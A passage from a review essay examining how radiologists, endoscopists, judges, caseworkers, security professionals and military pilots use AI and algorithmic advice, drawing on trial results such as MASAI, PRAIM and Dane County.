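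The aid's marks are also less often useful in real screening than in a test. In the 2003 test, CAD made 340 marks and picked out 16 of the 31 previously missed cancers, or one for every 21 marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that in real screening, even on the most optimistic view of CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one cancer they would otherwise have missed. A radiologist who has dismissed the last 2,000 marks will probably give the next one less attention than a participant in a test would.

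### The same radiologists in both places

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) compared radiologists' unaided performance in the clinic and in the laboratory. Nine experienced radiologists rated mammograms that they had personally read in the clinic, mixed with a common set. Both sets contained extra cancers. On the same images, the radiologists had on average performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and they had differed less from one another in the clinic (p < 0.01).

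A change in caution cannot easily explain this, because it would have improved either sensitivity or specificity at the expense of the other. Radiologists may concentrate harder when a woman's health depends on the answer, or the clinic may supply information and routines that a test leaves out. The choice of images can also bias such a comparison. If the set includes a cancer because the radiologist caught it in the clinic, the clinical reading is correct by definition, and the laboratory reading can only match it or do worse. The result therefore depends on how fairly the set represents the cancers each radiologist missed at work.

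Where radiologists take a test seems to matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* reports 562 readings of mammogram test sets by 335 Australian radiologists, some at workshops and some at their own clinics. It found no significant overall difference between the two settings. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to a setting, but the result suggests that holding a test in the workplace does not make it equivalent to real clinical work.

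If experts do worse in a test than in the clinic, the test can make an aid look better than it is. In the simple model of advice-taking, an aid helps people who follow it indiscriminately only if it is more accurate than they are. In an invented example, an aid is right 80% of the time, and radiologists switch to its answer in half of all disagreements, whether or not it is right. If radiologists without the aid are right 75% of the time in the laboratory and 85% of the time in the clinic, the aid raises their accuracy by 2.5 percentage points in the laboratory and lowers it by 2.5 points in the clinic. A laboratory effect can therefore reverse an aid's benefit even if people treat its advice the same way in both settings.

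### Newer AI in screening programmes

Recent European trials have had more favourable results. In screening programmes such as Sweden's and Germany's, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, so researchers can use AI to reorganise how they are read as well as to advise the radiologists.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a system in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also gave the radiologists detection support.

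*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three analyses. In the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.052). In the full trial, they found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%), while their reading workload fell by 44%.

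The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set for calling AI-supported reading no worse, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

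Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In a trial like this, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of these and interval cancers, so it can rise because radiologists find more cancers, including some that would never have caused harm. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections would have produced about two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

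#### How German radiologists used the AI

PRAIM, a study within Germany's national screening programme, included 119 radiologists at 12 sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two readers used the AI, compared with 5.7 when neither did. They recalled slightly fewer women with AI (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3), though that difference could be due to chance.

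The AI tagged over half of all mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If the radiologist had read one of these and judged it unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result. Experts have much better reason to take these alerts seriously than the marks from the old CAD, because one cancer was found for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every few thousand marks.

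The AI made no prediction when its confidence was low, which avoids the uncertain predictions that made radiologists less accurate in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. But the "normal" tags carry a risk of omission errors. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with no prediction. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group, where they read without the AI viewer. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The difference is of borderline statistical significance (p is about 0.06 by a simple test), and radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women, which does not suggest that they were approving the images without checking them properly. Even if all 16 missing cancers were omission errors, radiologists found many more through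 the safety net.

PRAIM's weakness is that radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI. Some used it to get quickly through the images tagged normal, then went back to their usual software for the rest. That left too many cancers in the control group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the adjustment. The raw recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), but the adjustment reversed this.

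Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan after learning of this behaviour and checked the new method in several ways. In one check, they compared groups that should not have differed because of the AI, and found a difference of only 0.8% (95% interval −9.9% to 11.6%), so some bias could remain. The method also gives most weight to radiologists who moved between the two viewers and little to those who nearly always or hardly ever used the AI. The 17.6% increase in detection is therefore mainly an estimate for radiologists who were willing to use both viewers.

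#### What carried over from the laboratory

Retrospective studies, in which researchers run an AI on old mammograms, had suggested that AI could help radiologists find more cancers with less reading. MASAI and PRAIM support both claims, although PRAIM's reduction in workload is a projection that assumes nobody reads the images tagged normal. The two studies differ on which cancers AI helps to find. In PRAIM, radiologists found one extra cancer per 1,000 women with AI. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) accounted for 0.6 per 1,000, and the increase in invasive cancer was not significant. In MASAI, sensitivity improved for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ.

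Neither MASAI nor PRAIM makes the same comparison as a reader study. MASAI compares two ways of organising a screening programme, one of which uses fewer readings. In PRAIM, the second reader and a consensus meeting could correct what the first reader did with the AI's advice. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did not see the AI's results while they read. The AI could send a mammogram to the consensus meeting on its own. A hospital cannot take an improvement in any of these programmes as evidence that its own radiologists will judge images better with AI on the screen.

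AI software that does well on old images may behave differently in a clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, against 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers connected it to 12 working sites, without letting it influence care, they had to reset its threshold because the incoming data differed. Software updates can also change how an AI performs. A newer version of an AI model of the kind used in MASAI gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version.

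### Whether experts stay the same once they have AI

A Polish study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that experts' own skill may decline after AI is introduced, whereas all of these comparisons assume that it stays constant. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the video. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, over a total of 1,443 procedures.

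If about half of the procedures came from each period, a simple 95% interval for the fall is roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. The true uncertainty may be larger, because 19 people performed all the procedures. The design is a bigger problem, because there was no comparison group that never received AI, so anything else that changed at the same time, such as the patients or the workload, could have caused the fall. Once AI is available, the patients doctors examine without it may also differ from those they examine with it. Sánchez treats before-and-after evidence as a signal to investigate, not as a demonstrated effect.

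Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which does not require a laboratory diagnosis.

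| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they were using it. It had no significant effect on the experienced group, and neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in the Polish study corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is still possible. Three of the six experienced doctors did worse in the last phase than in the first, and three did better.

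The two studies may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. That study lasted three years, however, and doctors' skills can improve over that time for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

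In some settings, experts studied before AI is deployed may therefore poorly represent those who work with it later, but the evidence does not yet show which settings or how large the difference is. The screening results are also limited to an early period, since Eisemann and colleagues collected their data while radiologists were still learning to use the AI. To measure a change in skill, researchers would need to introduce AI at randomly chosen hospitals and, at each of them, keep randomly assigning some patients to examinations without AI.

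Without a record of performance before deployment, researchers can mistake a loss of skill for a benefit of the AI. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI is introduced, and afterwards find them in 22.4% without it and 30% with it (the 30% is an invented figure). A trial that begins after the AI is introduced would put its benefit at 7.6 percentage points, but the improvement over the same doctors' original performance is 1.6 points.

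## Judges, caseworkers and online participants given risk scores

After every arrest, an American court has to decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home and on what terms. This requires predicting whether the defendant would commit a crime if released. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that prediction was right, whereas a radiologist can eventually learn which of the women they cleared had cancer. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which a formula calculates from facts such as age and past convictions, to estimate the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges are hard to recruit for experiments, so much of the early evidence on how people use these scores came from members of the public who took the judge's role online for a few dollars.

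### Online participants in the judge's place

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a score from the records of defendants whom courts in large US counties had released before trial. It used five facts about each defendant's age, alleged offence and criminal history, and was about as accurate as the scores courts use. They then recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read profiles of 25 defendants, which gave the same five facts plus race and gender, and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the score.

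Participants earned more for better predictions. The reward for a prediction p was 1 − (p − x)², worth at most 8 cents, where x was 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not.

| | Participants without the score | Participants with the score | The score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positives, at a threshold of 50% risk | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

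Seeing the risk score improved participants' predictions, but they would have done even better by copying it. The most confident participants did slightly worse than the rest, and participants could not tell whether the score had been accurate on the defendants they saw.

In the full set of records, 29.8% of released defendants broke the terms of their release. If the rate was the same among the defendants in the experiment, a participant who answered "30%" every time would have earned an average reward of about 0.791, slightly more than the average participant who saw the score. The score may therefore have helped mainly by correcting exaggerated ideas of how dangerous defendants are. A judge who has seen thousands of defendants may already know that most of them keep to the terms of their release, and so may benefit less from the score.

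Green and Chen also found what they call "disparate interactions". When the score was higher than the average unaided prediction, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white ones (p = 0.02). The absolute difference was small, with predictions rising by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones (p = 0.076). Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions against 22%), but race had no significant effect on this once the researchers accounted for criminal record and other facts. Participants seem to have added risk for prior convictions that the score had already counted. Findings on race also vary between online studies. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) notes that Dressel and Farid found that race made no difference to the predictions of participants on the same website.

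In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, whether each of 50 real defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. Participants answered alone, then saw the advice of a program that was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. They changed only 390 of 5,150 answers, and the gain implies that about 230 of these changes corrected a mistake and about 160 introduced one. The descriptions left out race, so the experiment provides no evidence about racial disparities.

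In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants were, if anything, more willing to give way to harsh advice than to lenient advice. The study's counts imply that participants who disagreed with harsh advice gave way at least 26% of the time, and those who disagreed with lenient advice at most 23%. The researchers conclude that lenient advice has more effect, because participants changed 260 answers to "will not reoffend" and only 130 to "will reoffend". But lenient advice contradicted participants far more often, in 1,149 answers against 309.

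#### What the researchers claimed about judges

Green and Chen wrote that it "remains an open question" how closely their results resemble what happens in court. They expected judges to be more skilled and better informed about the score than the study's participants, and possibly less willing to use it, since in one survey fewer than 10% of judges believed that a formula could beat their own predictions. They also thought that racial disparities could be larger in court, where a judge sees the defendant's face. Even so, they argued that their results cast doubt on the supposed benefits of risk scores and that courts should not expand the use of these scores without further studies.

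Grgić-Hlača and colleagues called their choice of participants the study's main limitation, but defended it because they worried that judges' differing experience of computer advice and attitudes to jail would distort a comparison. This is a weak reason to avoid judges, because a researcher can show each judge the score in a random half of cases and compare the two halves, as officials in Wisconsin were already doing with real defendants.

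### How far judges follow a score

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every decision about release before trial. Green and Chen summarise an evaluation by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson. Based on the score, 90% of defendants were recommended for immediate release without payment, but the share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then drifted back towards its old level.

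Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a much larger effect in borderline cases. She compared bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation, and estimates that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 50%. The two results are compatible, because a large change in borderline cases may hardly affect the total if most cases are not borderline. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to the official advice if a defendant they released commits a violent crime.

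In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2021), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges see a risk score when sentencing people for certain felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the study found no reliable evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. A 20-minute online session cannot detect this decline or the one in Kentucky.

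#### The trial in Dane County

Unlike these studies, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether officials were given the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated a score called the Public Safety Assessment for arrested people before their first hearing. If the case number was even, the official in charge received a printout with the score and a recommendation for either a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or cash bail, which the defendant must pay to be released.

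*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the decisions in the first 1,891 cases. The table shows how often the official's decision matched the recommendation.

| Recommendation | Agreement when the official had not seen it | Agreement when the official had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
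| All cases | 70% | 76% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' online experiment, agreement also rose by 5.6 points, from 71.7% to 77.3%. The exact match is a coincidence, since the scores, questions and defendants all differed, but people in both studies mostly kept to their own view.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full results, which show the same modest shift. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the official had the printout, compared with 58% without it. But new arrests, missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly.

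Griffin and colleagues suggest that the score separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in this county, and that bail had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If those people were spread evenly across cases, changing the decision for 13% of defendants would change the behaviour of fewer than 1% of all defendants. The trial could not have detected an effect that small, so the unchanged crime rate is weak evidence of how well the officials used the score.

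#### Thousands of cases, few decision-makers

Imai and colleagues refer to "the judge" in the singular. Griffin and colleagues refer to "Commissioners", the court officials who hold first hearings in Dane County, but do not say how many there were. A single county probably needs only a few, which limits the trial's conclusions much more than the number of defendants does.

Randomising the cases gives a trustworthy estimate of how the printout affected these officials' decisions. The estimate is less reliable for other judges, because adding cases cannot make up for having few judges, just as it cannot make up for having few radiologists in a reader study. Suppose the effect on agreement varies from one judge to another with a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure), and that one judge made all the decisions. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 10 points for that judge, but from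 about −5 to 16 for judges in general. If ten judges had divided the same cases among them, the interval for judges in general would be roughly 1 to 11.

Even these wider intervals are calculated as if the officials were a random sample of judges. Dane County agreed to an independent trial and was already changing its pretrial system, so its officials may have been unusually open to the score, or already making the decisions it was meant to encourage. An official who sees the score in half of all cases may also apply what they learn from it to the other half, which would make the measured effect too small. Imai and colleagues looked for signs that one case influenced another and found none.

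The trial therefore provides strong evidence that a risk score can fail to improve a court's results, but it is a weak guide to how much a typical judge would follow the score.

### Whether people do worse than the score

In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) cite both online experiments as evidence that novices working with an AI tend to be less accurate than the AI alone, and contrast them with studies of specialists. The Dane County data fit this contrast. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following every recommendation would have produced significantly more errors than the official's own decisions, at least for missed court dates and violent crime. The recommendations were too harsh, calling for cash bail for many people who would have caused no trouble.

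Ben-Michael and colleagues compare error rates with and without the printout. One kind of error is a signature bond for someone who then offends, and the other is cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. The court can count the first kind directly, but not the second, because nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. The number of errors of the second kind equals the number of defendants who would not offend on a signature bond, minus the number who received one and did not offend. The first of these numbers is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average with and without the printout, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other.

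Applying this to the counts that Imai and colleagues published gives an error rate with the printout that is 1.7 percentage points lower for new crime and 0.8 points higher for missed court dates. The standard error is about 3.7 points for both, so the early data cannot exclude a gain as small as the 1.4 points that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found online. It is therefore still unclear whether scores make these officials more accurate. The results differ more clearly from the online studies in how people performed compared with the score alone.

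#### What the professionals knew

The obvious explanation is that the officials had information the formula lacked. They read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes told them how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the crime. Green and Chen's participants knew only the facts already in the score, plus race and gender. This gave them almost no basis for improving on the score, so any departure from it was likely to make their predictions worse.

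More direct evidence comes from child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a technical fault that made the system display some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Some of this difference would appear even if they ignored the scores, because their own judgement would match a correct score more often than a wrong one. But their decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were giving it some weight. They had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which gave them a chance to notice that a score did not fit.

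Extra information does not always help, however. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, an analysis of bail decisions in New York, estimates that an algorithm could reduce the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. It suggests that judges treat irrelevant details as informative. The Dane County study compared judges with a simple score based on criminal history and age, which did not predict well there. As in the simple model of advice-taking, whether a judge does better than a formula may depend on how accurate the formula is.

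### Race and poverty

Studies of professionals give mixed support to the online finding about race. In Kentucky, Stevenson found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities, but Albright's earlier paper on the same state, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In Dane County, neither the early nor the final results show a change in racial fairness, although Imai and colleagues saw tentative signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men.

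Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) found the closest parallel to Green and Chen's result among judges. They gave each judge a written description of a hypothetical defendant, and varied whether the defendant was poor and whether the judge saw a risk score. The score made judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to imprison a relatively poor one, so professionals can also apply the same score differently to different groups. But the judges knew the case was invented, and they were choosing a sentence rather than predicting an arrest.

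*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found the opposite of what the online study would suggest. Black children were nearly twice as likely as other children with the same risk score to face an investigation. When staff could see the score, they investigated Black children with below-average risk much less often, at rates similar to those for other children. The suggested explanation is that a low score gave staff a reason to compare these children with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Black children were a small share of the sample, so the estimate needs confirmation elsewhere.

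This may be partly because Green and Chen's disparity appeared when the score was higher than people's own predictions, whereas the child-protection result concerns children with low scores. A score could plausibly reduce disparities when it lowers people's estimates of risk and widen them when it raises those estimates. If so, the effect in a particular court would depend on how its staff judged risk before seeing the score, which a study of online participants cannot show.

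### Skill, information, incentives and accountability

Practice is probably not the main reason judges' results differ from those of online participants, although judges have far more of it. Bail decisions do not provide the quick, clear feedback that produces expertise, and Shanteau's review placed court judges among the professionals who performed poorly despite their experience. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, which is much better feedback than any judge gets. This had no detectable effect on participants' answers or on how often they took advice, though each version of the test had only 20 participants.

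Information that the score lacks explains better than skill why professionals could outperform a score or recognise a wrong one. Researchers could test this by giving judges only the bare profiles that online participants saw, and giving online participants the police account and the lawyers' arguments. Whether judges kept their advantage with the bare profiles would show if it came from skill or from the extra information.

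Incentives help explain why judges sometimes follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In the online study, paying people for correct predictions did not make them follow the advice more often or become more accurate. Paying them for agreeing with it raised the share of answers they changed from about 8% to 14% or 16%. The reputational cover that Albright describes also rewards judges for agreeing, but only if something goes wrong. The online experiment reproduced this feature of the job because the researchers deliberately added a reward for agreement. Online participants ordinarily lose a few cents for a bad prediction and don't face voters, an appeal court or newspapers.

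Accountability can also lead professionals to depart from the score. The law requires Wisconsin officials to consider a defendant's ties to the community, so an official who simply copied the recommendation could be neglecting a duty. Requiring a supervisor's approval makes it harder for a caseworker to override the score, but it also lets someone else examine the reasons. The studies do not vary these duties separately from professionals' knowledge, so the relative importance of the two remains uncertain.

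### When a departure from the score is not an error

Researchers can score an online participant's prediction against what the defendant later did, but a judge makes a decision, and the law may require more than an accurate prediction. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame, but a researcher who measured only reoffending would call this leniency a mistake. Age is also one of the most important factors in the risk score, so judges who set it aside to be lenient towards young defendants lose much of the score's predictive value.

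Two judges who care only about risk can disagree without either being wrong, because the right decision depends on how bad each mistake is, as it did for the pilots with the engine-fire warning. Suppose both judges put a defendant's risk of a new crime at 30% and believe that cash bail would prevent it. A judge who considers needless bail as bad as a preventable crime should not impose bail, but one who considers the crime three times as bad should. Imai and colleagues similarly conclude that the recommendations in Dane County were unnecessarily severe unless the county considered a new crime very bad.

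The same decision could also count as an error in one state but not in another, because laws differ on which risks judges should consider. New York law limits judges to the risk that a defendant will miss court, while other places also include the risk of a new crime.

Another problem with Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure is that it treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended after a signature bond, whether or not bail would have stopped them. If Griffin and colleagues are right that bail changes the behaviour of only about one person in 20, most of these "correct" decisions do not prevent an offence. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) estimates that judges wrongly detained 39.7% of white defendants and 51.4% of Black defendants. The gap is large enough to deserve attention, but "wrongly" again refers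 to predicted behaviour, and the estimates depend on a statistical model of what detained people would have done if released.

A score may also change people's priorities. In a 2021 experiment, Green and Chen asked online participants to make release decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a score made participants' predictions more accurate but also led them to give more weight to risk when deciding whom to release, which slightly increased the racial disparity in detention. To find out whether judges respond the same way, researchers would have to ask them for a probability and a decision separately, as Agarwal and colleagues did with radiologists.

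## Security professionals and military pilots weighing an algorithm's advice

The officials in Dane County mostly kept to their own view of a defendant after seeing a recommendation. Many researchers would expect this, because they believe that experts take less advice from algorithms than novices do. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) summarises as a general finding that novices often depend heavily on an AI's advice, while experts tend to dismiss it, even though dismissing it may make their decisions worse. Experiments with US national security professionals, French military pilots and American cadets support only part of this claim.

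### How much of the advice people take

When the answer is a number, a person can accept part of the advice. Researchers therefore measure the weight on advice, which is how far the person moves towards it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone puts the chance of an event at 50%, sees advice of 20% and settles on 41%, they have moved 9 of the 30 points towards the advice, so the weight they gave it is 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully.

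Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure to compare advice from algorithms with advice from people. In three experiments, each with between 202 and 286 members of the public, the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers. The researchers told some people that it came from other participants and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm.

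| What participants estimated | Weight on advice "from people" | Weight on advice "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' positions in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How attractive one stranger would find another | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result on attraction, and on average the researchers expected the opposite.

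People can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, participants learned that an algorithm's estimate was based on 314 people's answers. They should have almost abandoned their own guesses in favour of that estimate, but they gave it an average weight of only 0.34.

### National security professionals

Logg and colleagues then gave four questions to 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors. One question asked for the man's weight. The other three each asked for the probability of an event, and the advice came from the average forecast in a public forecasting tournament.

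The researchers scored these forecasts with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors in the probabilities given to "yes" and "no". Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

| Event | Advice | What happened | Advice's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers over 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No, it sold 76,230 | 0.08 |
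| A North American country, the EU or a member state imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| The UK formally starts leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

The professionals gave advice less weight than the online participants did (p < 0.001), and less than the 0.30 to 0.35 usual in such research. The online participants again preferred the algorithm, but the professionals discounted both sources heavily. The two groups' final forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice supposedly came from people, but the online participants were more accurate when it supposedly came from an algorithm (p < 0.001). Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate.

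NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a briefing by Logg, correctly describes the professionals as relying less on algorithmic advice than average citizens did. The difference is convincing, but it isn't specific to algorithms, because the professionals also took little advice from people. Logg and colleagues cite a similar result from law, in which practising attorneys gave a second opinion on likely verdicts less weight than law students did.

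The conclusion about accuracy is weaker. Someone who copied the advice on all three events would have had an average Brier score of 0.68, which is worse than answering 50% every time. On the sanctions question, moving towards the advice made forecasts less accurate for anyone who had started above 12%, but would have made them more accurate for someone who had started at 5%. Whether discounting the advice helped therefore depends on people's first forecasts, and the published comparison covers only their final ones.

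Three events are also very few. If the sanctions had come a week later, the advice would have scored 0.03 on that question instead of 1.55, and its average would have been 0.18. The outcome of one event can therefore greatly change how foolish the professionals look for ignoring the advice, even if their answers are the same.

#### Were they experts on these questions?

Logg and colleagues call the professionals experts because of their work. The professionals reported making forecasts for their jobs more often than the online participants did, averaging 3.7 compared with 2.3 on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day"). With an average of 3.7, many of them cannot have been forecasting daily.

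The researchers did not expect either group to feel expert about Tesla's sales or a stranger's weight. The questions about sanctions and the UK were closer to the professionals' field, but political forecasting offers little of the regularity and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill. The results do not show that the professionals forecast better than the public. They may have been relying on expertise they lacked for these questions. If so, they were wrong to discount the advice, even if this particular advice was poor.

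### Military pilots choosing between a person and an AI

In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024), French military aircrew chose between two sources of advice. The scenario was close air support, in which an aircraft attacks targets on the ground near friendly troops. A human controller on the ground and an autonomous drone with AI each supplied an aerial image of the supposed target. The images showed different places that both matched the description, and participants had five seconds to choose one.

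The screen showed a reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% for each source. Participants made 64 choices, four for each of the 16 combinations. The researchers compared 37 student pilots with 37 operational pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons, who had flown actual close air support missions. The table shows how often each group chose the controller's image.

| Source with the higher stated reliability | Students | Operational aircrew |
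|---|---|---|
| Human controller | 76% | 89% |
| Neither | 60% | 71% |
| AI drone | 37% | 28% |

When the two sources were equally reliable, experienced aircrew favoured the controller over the AI (p < 0.001), the opposite of what Marchand and colleagues had predicted. The students leaned the same way, but their result could be chance (p = 0.07). According to the abstract, the preference was stronger among the experienced group, but the evidence for this is also inconclusive (p = 0.08). The difference between the groups was 11 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of −1 to 23 points.

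Going by the information on the screen, participants lose nothing by preferring the controller when the reliability labels are equal. Choosing the less reliable source is a clearer mistake. When the AI was more reliable, students chose the controller 37% of the time and operational aircrew 28%. When the controller was more reliable, students chose the AI 24% of the time and aircrew 11%. The aircrew therefore followed the stated reliability more closely in both cases, although the difference was not significant when the AI was more reliable (p = 0.25). As a group, they do not appear to dismiss algorithms.

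The students were 20 to 28 years old and the operational aircrew 29 to 46, so the result could be due to age rather than experience. Marchand and colleagues also suggest that people who know the real mission may take its risks more seriously, and that squadron training may make their choices more uniform. Experienced aircrew had worked with human controllers but not with this imaginary drone, so they may have had reasons besides the percentage on the screen to trust a controller.

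Marchand and colleagues conclude that participants showed no automation bias, by which they mean a preference for the automated source. The task gave participants no independent evidence to check, and neither image was the right answer. The result therefore does not conflict with the evidence that airline pilots followed a false fire warning despite contrary indicators. It also cannot show whether either group's choices would lead to more accurate attacks.

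### Knowing about AI and knowing the job

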